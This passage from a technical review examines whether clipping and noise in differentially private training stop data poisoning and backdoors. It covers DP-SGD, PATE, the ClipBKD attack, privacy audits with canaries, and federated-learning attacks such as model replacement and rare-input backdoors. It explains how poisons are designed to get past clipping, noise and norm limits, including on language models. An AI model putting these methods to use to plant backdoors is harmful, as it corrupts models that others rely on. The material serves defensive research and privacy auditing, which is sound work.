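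The evidence for clipping is also limited. The paper's appendix gives 20 targets for this experiment, so the shares of 45%, 60% and 50% correspond to 9, 12 and 10 targets, and the differences between the clipping norms may be due to chance. More importantly, the experiments include noise without clipping and clipping without noise, but never both together, so they cannot show how noise affects a poison whose gradient is already clipped.

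### Backdoors under DP-SGD

Razmi and colleagues did combine the two. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report detailed results for CIFAR-10. For that dataset, they trained a small classifier on the output of a fixed ResNet-50 network pre-trained on ImageNet. In their BadNets-type backdoor attack, the attacker put a 4 × 4 patch in the corner of half the images from a chosen base class and relabelled them as a chosen target class. These 2,500 images made up 5% of the training set. Without a defence, the model reached an accuracy of 91.24% and classified 98.1% of the patched test images from the base class as the target class.

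Razmi and colleagues tested the effect of noise by fixing the clipping norm at 1.2 and raising the noise multiplier. Accuracy and attack success rate both fell, at rates that depended on the optimiser. This is evidence that noise has an effect separate from that of clipping.

When C was varied at a fixed noise multiplier of 5.6, neither accuracy nor attack success rose or fell steadily. With plain SGD, the way attack success changed with C depended on the learning rate. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with a small learning rate and a small C, the model learned little about normal images but still learned the patch, which looks the same every time.

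Part of the reason may be that C also changes the step size. When most gradients are longer than C, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, which in plain SGD has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise found that the two settings had the same effect in their MNIST experiments. A study that varies C without retuning the learning rate therefore tests clipping and step size together.

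A weaker attack poisoned 10% of the base class, which is 500 images or 1% of the training set. Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which each method kept the attack success rate at or below 1%. For DP-SGD this was ε = 2, which gave an accuracy of 88.67%, a loss of 2.6 percentage points.

Several features of the design favour the defence. The noise affected only a small classifier on top of a pre-trained network. The choice of ε relied on measured attack success, which a real defender would not know. The 98.1% baseline comes from the attack with five times as many poisons, so comparing against it overstates the improvement if 500 patches would have worked less well without a defence.

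As in the tests of DP-SGD on larger networks, group privacy gives no guarantee against 500 poisoned examples. The result is therefore consistent with Oprea and Jagielski's view that something other than the privacy guarantee stops the attack.

### Teacher ensembles and label privacy

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a private training method that does not clip gradients. It works as follows.

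1. Split the private data into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each.
2. Let the teachers vote on the labels of a set of unlabelled public images, with noise added to the votes.
3. Discard the images on which too few teachers agree.
4. Train a "student" model on the remaining images and release only the student.

Against the strong attack, PATE without noise gave the best combination of accuracy and protection of all the methods. PATE has no privacy guarantee without noise, so the protection must come from the voting. Requiring more agreement in the vote lowered the attack success rate with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise to the votes also lowered the attack success rate, but with a large loss of accuracy.

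PATE resembles Deep Partition Aggregation, but that method's certificate would not cover this attack. The 40,000 private images were split among 200 teachers, so each teacher trained on 200. If the split was random, about ten of those carried the patch, so the attacker could have influenced every teacher. PATE more likely worked because ten examples were too few for many teachers to learn the patch reliably. When the teachers disagreed about a patched image, it missed the threshold of 180 votes out of 200 and never reached the student. PATE's drawback is that it needs unlabelled public data, here 10,000 images.

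Two other methods give label privacy, a weaker guarantee that covers changes to an example's label but not to the example itself. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and then uses the model's predictions to estimate the true ones. LP-2ST trains a first model on part of the data with randomised labels. It then randomises the remaining labels only among the classes that the first model predicts are most likely. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at the settings that kept the weaker attack's success rate at or below 1%.

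| Method | ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE without noise | none | 85.02% | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 2 (labels only) | 89.53% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 0.9 (labels only) | 79.9% | 58 s |

ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time. Label noise is a suitable defence against this attack because the backdoor depends on false labels. The guarantee does not cover clean-label poisons.

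### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the attacks. Oprea and Jagielski count any increase in the target's loss as a gain for the attacker, and noise can raise that loss without any poison. A backdoor succeeds only if the model learns to connect the patch with a particular class. Noise that stops a model learning rare patterns can therefore prevent a backdoor, even while it makes the model worse at classifying ordinary points near a boundary.

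The algorithms also differ in how they add noise. Objective perturbation adds it once, so a single unlucky draw shifts the finished model, while DP-SGD adds new noise at every step, and some of it cancels out. Razmi and colleagues searched for a good optimiser and learning rate for each method, whereas the clipping experiment by Oprea and Jagielski used one fixed configuration and varied only C.

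Studies still conflict over whether noise protects a model once its gradients are clipped. Oprea and Jagielski argue that a more private model should not be more robust. They acknowledge that Du and colleagues found in 2019 that private training helped against backdoors, and suggest that larger networks may respond differently from linear models. The results of Razmi and colleagues support a benefit from noise, but Hong and colleagues found that adding noise to clipping gave no further protection against label flipping.

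Even for backdoors, gradient shaping may help mostly because the model learns less. In the noise experiment, accuracy fell along with attack success, and a defender might get a similar result by stopping training early or using a smaller model. A clearer test would train the same model against the same attack with neither clipping nor noise, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both, then compare attack success at equal accuracy.

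### The cost to rare examples

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran those four versions on MNIST with no attacker and only 500 images of the digit 8. The model classified 97% of the 8s correctly with neither clipping nor noise, and 93% with either one alone. With both, at a privacy budget of 6.23, it classified only 77% of the 8s correctly, while accuracy on the common digits dropped only from 99% to 98%.

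After clipping, the two or so 8s in a batch could contribute a total length of only about 2C, against noise of 0.8C in every coordinate. If no noise is added, these small contributions still add up over many steps. Noise alone did not obscure the 8s either, because their unclipped gradients were longer than 20. When the two are combined, clipping keeps the 8s' gradients small enough for the noise to obscure them. Longer training did not close the gap, and with only 50 images of the digit, the model could not learn it at any ε below 10.

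The weaker backdoor in the CIFAR-10 experiment was about as rare, with 500 patched images among 50,000. DP-SGD treats a rare digit and a rare trigger in the same way, so its protection against small backdoors and its harm to small groups are probably the same effect. Settings that suppress the patch could even suppress natural rare patterns first, because a patch that is identical in every image is easier to learn than a digit that everyone writes differently.

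A toy example from Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, makes the trade-off exact. A model estimates the average of a dataset in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1. Each value x pulls the estimate m towards itself with a gradient of size |x − m|. For a clipping norm C below 0.6, the estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

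0.6 · m = 0.4 · C, so m = 2C/3

With C = 0.6, the estimate is the true average, 0.4. With C = 0.3 it is 0.2, and as C approaches zero it approaches 0, the majority's value. An estimate of 0 is a serious error if the 1s represent people from a smaller group, but it is correct if they are poisons.

In a study of fairness, Zhao and colleagues examined adaptive clipping, which lowers C as gradients shrink during training. They found that C could collapse in the same way in real training, so they added a lower limit. On Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST with one rare digit, the limit raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without a limit, and by 5 points over a constant C. By the same arithmetic, the limit would also preserve the influence of poisons.

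In one test in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 0.68 on a rare class and by 0.07 on common ones. On two sets of personal records, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites a study in which PATE affected groups less unequally than DP-SGD did at similar levels of privacy.

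Better tuning only partly solves the problem. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and co-workers suggested that private models can be as fair as ordinary ones if developers choose settings for private training instead of reusing those of an ordinary model. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets at ε = 5. With reused settings, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Tuning for private training raised overall accuracy on all six datasets and narrowed the gap on three, but it returned the gap to the level of ordinary training on only one of the four where DP-SGD had widened it. It did not significantly narrow the gap on either image dataset.

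Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why private training does worse on rare examples. Both use simplified image data in which part of each image carries the useful feature and the rest is background. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can classify unusual images by memorising details that are typical of their class. Clipping shrinks each step of that memorisation, and noise disturbs what the network has already stored. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, ordinary models were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, while private models did significantly worse on the unusual ones.

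*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* gives an upper bound on the loss for each group in the data. Leaving out constants and the width of the network, the part of the bound that comes from privacy noise is

s · (u + v) / (C · q · u)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged update, u is the strength of the group's feature, v is the strength of the background and q is the group's share of the data. A rare group (small q) or a weak feature (small u) makes the term larger.

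If the same formula holds for a backdoor, making the trigger stronger helps the attacker against the noise at first, but once u is much larger than v, the term levels off at s/(C · q). After that, only adding more poisoned examples helps. However, the paper does not study triggers, and an upper bound cannot prove that an attack will succeed.

The paper also gives a reason for caution about the small accuracy loss in the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests. It trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Some of the decline may come from the small amount of fine-tuning data, but the result suggests that pre-training reduces the accuracy lost to DP-SGD only when the new task resembles the old one. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 do resemble each other, since both consist of photographs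 of everyday objects and animals.

### How much accuracy a privacy guarantee costs

Ertan and van Dijk show in January 2026 how little room there is for a strong guarantee at low noise. Imagine an observer who sees every noisy update and tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. Let κ measure how far the observer can improve on random guessing, from 0 for no improvement to about 0.71 for certainty. If one pass through shuffled data takes M steps, then at least one of these must hold:

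σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the noise threshold is 0.29. With noise below this threshold, κ is at least 0.31, so the observer can bring both error rates down to about 28%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The guarantee then cannot rule out that a single poisoned example raises the probability of some outcome from 28% to 72%. The threshold depends on the logarithm of M, so more data hardly lowers it. With batches of 256, it is still about 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images.

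Noise at the threshold already lowers accuracy substantially. With 25 passes through CIFAR-10, it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 82.2% to 43.4% with batches of 128, and from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512. A language model with 136 million parameters that sorted news articles by topic lost less accuracy, falling from 91.4% to 82.6%. This much noise still does not provide a useful privacy guarantee. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25.

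The theorem is more reliable than the accuracy figures. Ertan and van Dijk chose the clipping norm with noise present, but they took the other training settings from ordinary training, and these often work poorly for private training. A small convolutional network in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* reached 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, while the ResNet-18 reached 43.4% with a far weaker privacy guarantee. Even 58% is well below what ordinary training achieves.

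The theorem also assumes a more powerful opponent than most poisoners, one who sees every update and only has to detect an example. A poisoner usually sees none of the updates and has to cause a specific error. DP-SGD can therefore stop some attacks with less noise than the threshold, but a defender who uses less has to show by experiment that it works.

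## Attacks designed to get past clipping and noise

An attacker who knows that the defender clips gradients and adds noise can design poisons with that in mind. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) introduced ClipBKD, the best-studied example. In the setting most favourable to the attack, with clipping but no noise, a statistical test could tell poisoned models from clean ones almost every time. Later audits of DP-SGD have detected planted examples nearly as well as the privacy guarantee allows, though mostly with access that a poisoner would not have. But detecting a poison is easier than causing a particular error, and it is hard to find published attacks that are designed to cause one and account for per-example clipping.

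### What the attacker can change

Clipping limits the length of each gradient, but the attacker can still choose how many poisons to plant, which way their gradients point and, to some extent, when they take effect. Hong and colleagues found on Purchase-100 that a few extra poisons can make up for tight clipping.

Extra poisons help most when their gradients point in the same direction. If 100 poisons each have a clipped gradient of length C, the sum has length 100C when the directions are the same, but typically only 10C when they are unrelated, because the length then grows with the square root of the number of poisons.

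The attacker can also pick a direction in which clean examples vary little. Clean gradients differ from batch to batch, and this variation masks the effect of a poisoned gradient much as added noise does. Suppose the sum of the clean gradients varies by 20C along one direction and by 0.1C along another. A poisoned gradient of length C is then a twentieth of the variation along the first direction but ten times the variation along the second.

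A poisoned example also has more relative influence when clean gradients are short, as they are late in training or when someone retrains a finished model. An attacker who plants data in advance can target the retraining data but cannot choose the step at which a poisoned example enters a batch, though clients in federated learning have more control over timing. However, the poisoned example's own gradient shrinks once the model has learned it. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) planted specially designed images and observed every update. They found stronger evidence of the images in the first 250 steps than in all 2,500 steps together.

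An attacker with a specific goal has less freedom to choose a direction. For example, to make a model misclassify a particular photograph of a dog, the attacker needs poisons that push in a direction that changes the prediction for that photograph, and clean photographs may vary a lot in that direction.

### How ClipBKD avoids the need for long gradients

A standard backdoor relies on wrong labels. In logistic regression, a wrong label lengthens the gradient (p − y)·x by making the error p − y large. Doubling the error halves the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs if gradients aren't clipped, but with clipping, a larger error makes no difference once the gradient is longer than the clipping threshold C.

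Clipping also shrinks the whole gradient, including the patch's part. Jagielski and colleagues used a white square of 5 × 5 pixels, which has Euclidean length 5 if a white pixel counts as 1. If the rest of the image has length 12, the whole image has length 13, and the square's part of the clipped gradient is at most 5/13 of the clipping threshold C, or 0.38C. The rest of the gradient falls on pixels that ordinary pictures also use, where the variation among clean gradients can hide it.

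ClipBKD designs the whole image so that its gradient lies where clean gradients are small. The ideal choice would depend on the model's parameters, which change at every step. In logistic regression the error p − y is never larger than 1, which gives a limit that does not depend on the parameters:

average of (g_p · g)² ≤ average of (x_p · x)²

Here x_p is the poison, x is a clean example, g_p and g are their gradients, and the average is over the clean data. The paper states this limit for variances instead of average squares. The variance version can fail, for example when x_p · x is the same for every clean example. However, the attack's calculation minimises the average square, for which the limit holds.

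For a poison of fixed length, the right-hand side is smallest along the direction in which the clean data extend least. ClipBKD finds this direction with singular value decomposition, places the poison along it, gives the poison about the same length as an ordinary example, and labels it with the class that the model considers least likely.

A calculation for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large parameters, shows how much the direction matters. Take two training sets that differ only in the label of one poison of length 1, where the two labels are one unit apart. The distance between the two fitted models is

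1 / (λ + s + 1)

where s is the sum of the squared components of the clean data along the poison's direction. With λ = 1, the distance is 0.5 if the clean data have no component in that direction, but only about 0.001 if s is 1,000. A poison of the same length therefore moves the model about 500 times as far in the first case.

### From detection to a lower bound on ε

Differential privacy limits how much k poisoned examples can change the probability of any outcome. Jagielski and colleagues use this limit to test claimed values of ε. If an experiment finds a change above the limit, the true ε must be larger than claimed.

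1. Train 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data. Choose the threshold on the models' response to the poison that best separates the two groups.
2. Train another 500 models of each kind, and count how many in each group exceed the threshold.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious low estimate p₁ for the poisoned models and a cautious high estimate p₀ for the clean ones. Together the estimates hold with 99% confidence.
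4. Report ln(p₁/p₀)/k as the lower bound on ε.

The last step is to solve the group privacy bound for ε, with δ = 0. Suppose k is 1, and 300 of the 500 poisoned models and 200 of the 500 clean ones exceed the threshold. The raw shares would give a bound of 0.41, but the cautious estimates reduce it to about 0.17.

The number of models also limits how high a lower bound on ε the test can give. Even if all 500 poisoned models and no clean ones exceed the threshold, the test shows only that p₁ is at least 0.989 and p₀ is at most 0.011. The resulting lower bound is 4.54, even if the true ε is infinite.

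One test dataset had 6,000 FashionMNIST pictures of T-shirts and trousers. With clipping and no noise, the standard backdoor gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, while ClipBKD reached the ceiling of 4.54. An observer who sees one model, equally likely to be clean or poisoned, could correctly guess which it is at most 53% of the time if ε were 0.11, and at most 99% of the time if it were 4.54.

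The gap between 0.11 and 4.54 probably overstates the advantage of ClipBKD's design, because ClipBKD reached 4.54 only when every run started from identical weights. In the paper's direct comparison on FashionMNIST, ClipBKD beat the standard backdoor by an average factor of 3.84. Multiplying 0.11 by that factor gives about 0.42, which is also ClipBKD's result with the usual random initial weights, C = 1 and no noise.

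### The effect of noise, clipping norm and initial weights

The table shows the lower bounds that ClipBKD achieved against a small neural network on the same clothing pictures. Each figure is the best result from one, two, four or eight poisons. C and the spread of the random initial weights vary by row, and the noise multiplier σ varies by column.

| Initial weights | C | σ = 0 (no guarantee) | σ = 0.73 (ε = 16) | σ = 1.55 (ε = 4) | σ = 5.02 (ε = 1) |
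|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 4.54 | 2.15 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Identical | 1 | 4.54 | 2.16 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Identical | 2 | 4.54 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Half the usual spread | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Half the usual spread | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Half the usual spread | 2 | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Usual spread | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Usual spread | 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
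| Usual spread | 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Twice the usual spread | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Twice the usual spread | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Twice the usual spread | 2 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Noise clearly reduced the bound when the initial weights were identical, while the clipping norm C had no consistent effect. With random initial weights, C often affected the bound more than noise did, which is surprising at first because C is not used to calculate ε.

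An extended version of the earlier signal-to-noise ratio explains the pattern. Besides the added noise, the variation in clean gradients and in the initial weights can also hide a poison. The ratio becomes

γmCT / √(T·(σ²C² + v²) + a²)

where γ is the sampling rate, m the number of poisons and T the number of steps. Along the poison's direction, v is the standard deviation of the summed clean gradients at each step, and a is that of the initial weights, multiplied by b/η to put it in the same units.

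ClipBKD keeps v small. If the initial weights are identical, a is zero, so without added noise almost nothing hides the poison and the test gives its maximum result. With added noise, C cancels out of the ratio. With random initial weights and no noise, the ratio depends on C/a, so halving C should have the same effect as doubling the spread of the weights. The measurements roughly agree. The bound was 0.79 at C = 2 with the usual spread and 0.95 at C = 1 with half that spread. It was 0.10 at C = 0.5 with the usual spread and 0.09 at C = 1 with twice that spread.

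Initial weights matter so much here because clean examples hardly push the model along ClipBKD's direction, so they neither reverse the poison's effect nor erase the random starting values. Training on Purchase-100 lasted longer and included a penalty on large weights, which pulls the starting values towards zero. With the usual initial weights, C = 1 and no noise, the bound reached 3.08 on Purchase-100, compared with 0.42 on the clothing pictures.

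Random initial weights and a small C therefore gave some protection. They reduced accuracy only slightly in this easy task, since every model in the table reached 96–98% on the training data. But the bounds are per poison, so if a bound of 0.10 came from eight poisons, together they made the outcome about 2.2 times as likely. A developer who retrains a public model loses much of the protection, because an attacker can download the same starting weights.

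### Why a detectable poison may do no harm

The test checks for any reliable difference in how the model responds to the poison. Suppose the loss on a planted image is always close to 2.3 in clean models and close to 1.9 in poisoned ones. The test would separate the two groups almost perfectly, even though the model's probability for the planted label would have risen only from 10% to 15% and its prediction might not change.

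ClipBKD's design also limits its harm to ordinary inputs. It moves a linear model along a direction v for which v · x is close to zero on clean examples, so the model's scores for those examples barely change. The poison could affect inputs that contain the same unusual pattern, as a backdoor does, but Jagielski and colleagues do not report how often it causes a misclassification. Their results show that a poison can still influence a model trained with clipping, but not that an attacker can use that influence to cause a chosen error on a normal image.

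### How close later audits come to the theoretical limit

Researchers have since used planted examples, often called canaries, mainly to check privacy guarantees. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) compared six attackers with increasing powers in *Adversary Instantiation*. The weakest only queried the finished model about an ordinary example. On CIFAR-10 with a stated ε of 4, it correctly flagged 1.7% of the models trained on the example and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others, which gave a lower bound of 0.31 on ε.

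Seeing every intermediate model helped the attacker only slightly. Changing the planted example during training helped more, raising the bound on shopping records from 0.25 to 0.37 at a stated ε of 2. Inserting gradients directly helped even more. The strongest attacker also built a dataset that the initial model already classified perfectly, so the clean gradients were zero, and set the learning rate to zero so they stayed that way. This attacker reached a bound of 3.6 out of 4, but the training run would never produce a useful model.

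Two years later, Nasr and colleagues came close to the limit on real datasets. They inserted a gradient with a single non-zero entry and observed every update. They needed only two training runs because they used the known mathematical form of the noise instead of estimating the probabilities of rare outcomes directly. When they planted images instead of gradients, they still came close to the limit for ε below 10 on one network design, as long as they could see the updates.

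Newer methods use one training run with many canaries, each included or left out at random, and the auditor guesses which were included. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) used 10,000 inserted gradients and nearly reached the theoretical value. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reached 63–84% of it. In both audits, the auditor observed the training from inside.

It is more realistic to assume that a poisoner has access only to the finished model, and the bounds are then usually much lower. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested ClipBKD in this setting on larger networks than the original study used. The table compares audits with different levels of access.

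| Audit | What the auditor plants | What the auditor sees | Stated ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversary Instantiation*, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary image | Final model's outputs | 4 | 0.31 |
| *Adversary Instantiation*, constructed data | Gradients | Every update | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Gradients | Every update | 8 | 7.09 |
| Nasr and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Blank or mislabelled image | Final model | 8 | about 1.6 |
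| Modi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ClipBKD image | Final model | 10 | 2.93 |
| Modi and colleagues, MNIST | ClipBKD image | Final model | 10 | 3.46 |

The two ClipBKD results come from audits of 400 models each, all with the same initial weights, which helps the auditor. Modi and colleagues also warn that two common shortcuts, which they and earlier researchers used, can inflate the lower bound. One is choosing the threshold on the same models that provide the measurement. The other is assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution and extrapolating from it.

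A low bound may only mean that the audit was weak. The 2026 paper cites a 2024 audit that came close to the theoretical limit using only a planted image and the final model. One failed attack therefore doesn't show that the real protection is much stronger than the stated ε.

In these audits, even very tight clipping did not hide a planted image when no noise was added. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the image and 1,000 without it. The lower bounds on ε were 23.4 at C = 0.1, 26.8 at C = 1 and 41.0 at C = 10, where the highest possible result was 44.0. Bounds this large depend on the Gaussian assumption, since counting errors in 1,000 runs cannot support a bound above about 5.6. If δ is 0.00001, the three bounds correspond to telling the two groups apart roughly 97%, 98% and 99.8% of the time.

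The same study tested a faulty program that clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient. The program's reported ε was 1.27, but the audit showed that the true value was above 35.

### Filtering before clipping

ClipBKD's poisoned examples can have large gradients before clipping, even though the attack does not need them. Modi and colleagues exploited this by adding a filter to DP-SGD. After each pass through the data, the filter removed the examples in each class whose gradients had the largest single entry. This reduced ClipBKD's lower bound to zero on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, while test accuracy fell by only 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points respectively.

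The filter keeps the original privacy guarantee because each example's score depends only on that example and the privately trained model. A score based on the dataset's average gradient would not have this property. The filter still lowered the bound when simulated training was used to optimise canaries to evade it.

The filter has not been proven to work against larger attacks. It removed five images per class after each of 100 passes, so if an attacker put 500 poisons in one class, some would stay in the data until the end of training. In total, it removed 10% of CIFAR-10 and 8.3% of MNIST, and nearly all of those images were clean. The paper reports little harm to minority groups when the groups are large enough or the filter removes few examples.

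### Attacks that pursue a chosen error

Unlike an auditor, who can choose whichever effect is easiest to detect, a poisoner needs a useful one. Geiping and colleagues adapted gradient matching for an attacker who knows the noise level. While making the poisons, the attacker clips their combined gradient and adds new noise to it each time the program measures how well it aligns with the target's gradient. The researchers call this a trivial countermeasure and found that it worked well as a basic counter-attack.

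Simulating the noise changes what the attacker looks for. Gradient matching normally ignores the length of the combined poisoned gradient s. Noise of length n, in a random direction, reduces its cosine similarity with the target's gradient by a factor of about

‖s‖ / √(‖s‖² + n²)

A longer s keeps more of its alignment, so the attacker now benefits from longer gradients, up to the clipping limit. Per-example clipping would restrict the attacker's use of longer gradients by limiting each image's contribution. But the experiment clipped whole batches, so it does not show how well the adapted attack would work against DP-SGD.

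Borgnia and colleagues' adaptive attacker did slightly better than the ordinary one at their lower noise level, but the difference could be due to chance. Testing the adaptive attacker at the higher noise level, which stopped almost all ordinary attacks, would be more useful.

Other attacks address part of the problem. Ma and colleagues optimised poisons through private training by averaging over many possible draws of the noise, but their learners did not clip gradients. One of the attackers in *Adversary Instantiation* trained its own models with DP-SGD and altered an image until those models had a high loss on it, but the aim was to make the image detectable, not to cause an error. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also designs examples to be detected, called canaries. It adjusts them using metagradients, which measure how a change to the training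 data would affect the result of training. Against DP-SGD, these canaries beat earlier ones at larger values of ε, but less consistently at smaller values.

An attacker can still do this kind of optimisation when gradients are clipped. Lengthening a gradient beyond C has no further effect, but the attacker can calculate how a small change to the poison would change the gradient's direction. To account for the random noise, the attacker can average over simulated noise, as Ma and colleagues did. The main obstacle is probably computation, since DP-SGD is already slow and the attacker would have to simulate many steps of it repeatedly.

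The lack of attacks designed to get past clipping and noise weakens every favourable result for DP-SGD. Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope had low success rates against it using poisons designed for ordinary training. Clipping and noise may hold up better against an adapted attack than random crops and flips did, but the published experiments don't show whether they would.

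## Evidence from federated learning

Few published attacks try to cause a chosen error under per-example clipping, but researchers have spent years attacking a related form of clipping in federated learning. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model while each keeps its data to itself. The results apply only partly to DP-SGD, because the clipping applies to everything a client contributes in a round, and a malicious client has more freedom than someone who only plants data.

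### Clipping a client's whole update

In each round, a server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each one trains the model on its own data, often for several passes, and sends back the change in the parameters, called its update. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model. If K clients with equal weight send updates Δ₁ to Δ_K, the new model is

θ ← θ + (1/K) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

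Client-level clipping multiplies each client's update Δ by min(1, M/‖Δ‖), which limits its norm to M. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient in the same way. If the server also adds enough noise, the model satisfies client-level differential privacy, and ε then bounds the influence of a whole client.

A malicious client can send any update it likes, whereas a data poisoner has to find examples whose gradients point in a useful direction. The simplest attack by a malicious client, model replacement, relies on sending a very long update. The client trains a backdoored model θ* and sends K·(θ* − θ), where θ is the current shared model and K is the number of updates being averaged. Late in training the honest updates are short, so the average moves the shared model almost exactly to θ*.

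Clipping prevents this, because m malicious clients can contribute at most mM/K to the average in one round. However, updates that point in the same direction still add up in full, as the gradients of individual examples do.

Other features of federated learning do not carry over to per-example clipping. A client's update combines many training steps on hundreds or thousands of examples, so one malicious client in a hundred is a much larger threat than one poisoned example in a hundred. A malicious client can also write its own update or ignore the training rules, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. The closest match to data poisoning is a malicious client that trains normally on poisoned data.

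### Early success for norm limits

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) tested model replacement against clipping and server noise. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a single round (50 of 1,000). Tight clipping and strong noise stopped it but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues got better results from milder settings in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 3,383 clients who each held about 100 digits in their own handwriting. Thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 chosen writers as 1s. One malicious client took part either in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients being malicious, or in every tenth round (0.33%). Without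 a defence, the attack weakened when the share of malicious clients fell below 1%.

The attacker in these tests knew the norm limit, M. It trained the backdoored model while keeping the parameters within a distance of M/30 of the shared model, then multiplied the change by 30. With one malicious client in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on the main task. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2, so the limit left nearly all of them unchanged. A limit of 5 failed by itself, but adding slight noise weakened the attack.

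Sun and colleagues warned that their attack might not be the best possible under a norm limit, especially for an attacker who can plan over several rounds. Their honest clients could also hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack, and training on those examples would undo part of the damage.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) removed that source of correction by choosing inputs that honest clients were unlikely to have. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". For EMNIST, they took 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records and labelled them "1". They ran similar attacks on models trained on ImageNet and on tweets, and on a model that predicts the next word.

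They tried three versions of the attack:

- The malicious client trains normally on a mixture of ordinary data and mislabelled rare inputs.
- The client also moves its model back towards the shared one at intervals during training, so that its update stays within the norm limit.
- The client keeps its change even smaller, then scales it up before sending it, as in model replacement.

In the tests against defences, one malicious client took part in every tenth round. The norm limit was 2 for both image datasets and 1.5 for tweets. The versions of the attack that controlled the length of the update got past every defence tested. Norm clipping slowed but did not stop the version that trained normally, the one closest to data poisoning.

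The EMNIST result is striking next to the earlier one. Both studies used 3,383 clients with 30 in each round. If all clients have equal weight, a malicious client with a limit of 3 can move the average by up to 0.1 in every round, and Sun and colleagues found that this was not enough. In the later study, with a limit of 2 and an attack every tenth round, the attacker can move it by up to 0.067 every ten rounds, which is 15 times less over the same period. The networks and their starting points differed, but the choice of inputs probably explains much of the gap.

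Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving honest clients some of the rare inputs with correct labels. The attack weakened in all five tasks, although it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare inputs. A data poisoner can also use rare inputs against DP-SGD, because mislabelling them doesn't require control over the update.

The paper also has a theorem on how small a backdoor can be. Suppose that changing each of n rare inputs by at most a would make the network give the attacker's chosen answer. Then the attacker can get the same answers on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights of one layer, with a change no larger than

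a · √n / ρ

where ρ measures how distinct the examples are from one another inside that layer. The altered layer gives the same output as before on all the clean data, much like the low-variance directions that ClipBKD uses. If the bound is small, a norm limit has little to catch. But the proof needs a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, clean and rare together. EMNIST has more than 340,000 examples, so the theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments.

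Adding enough noise to the averaged model stopped the attack on CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy, more so on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on other images. DP-SGD showed the same trade-off between resisting backdoors and learning rare clean examples on handwritten digits. Smaller networks were also harder to backdoor but less accurate on the main task.

### Noise from the clients or from the server

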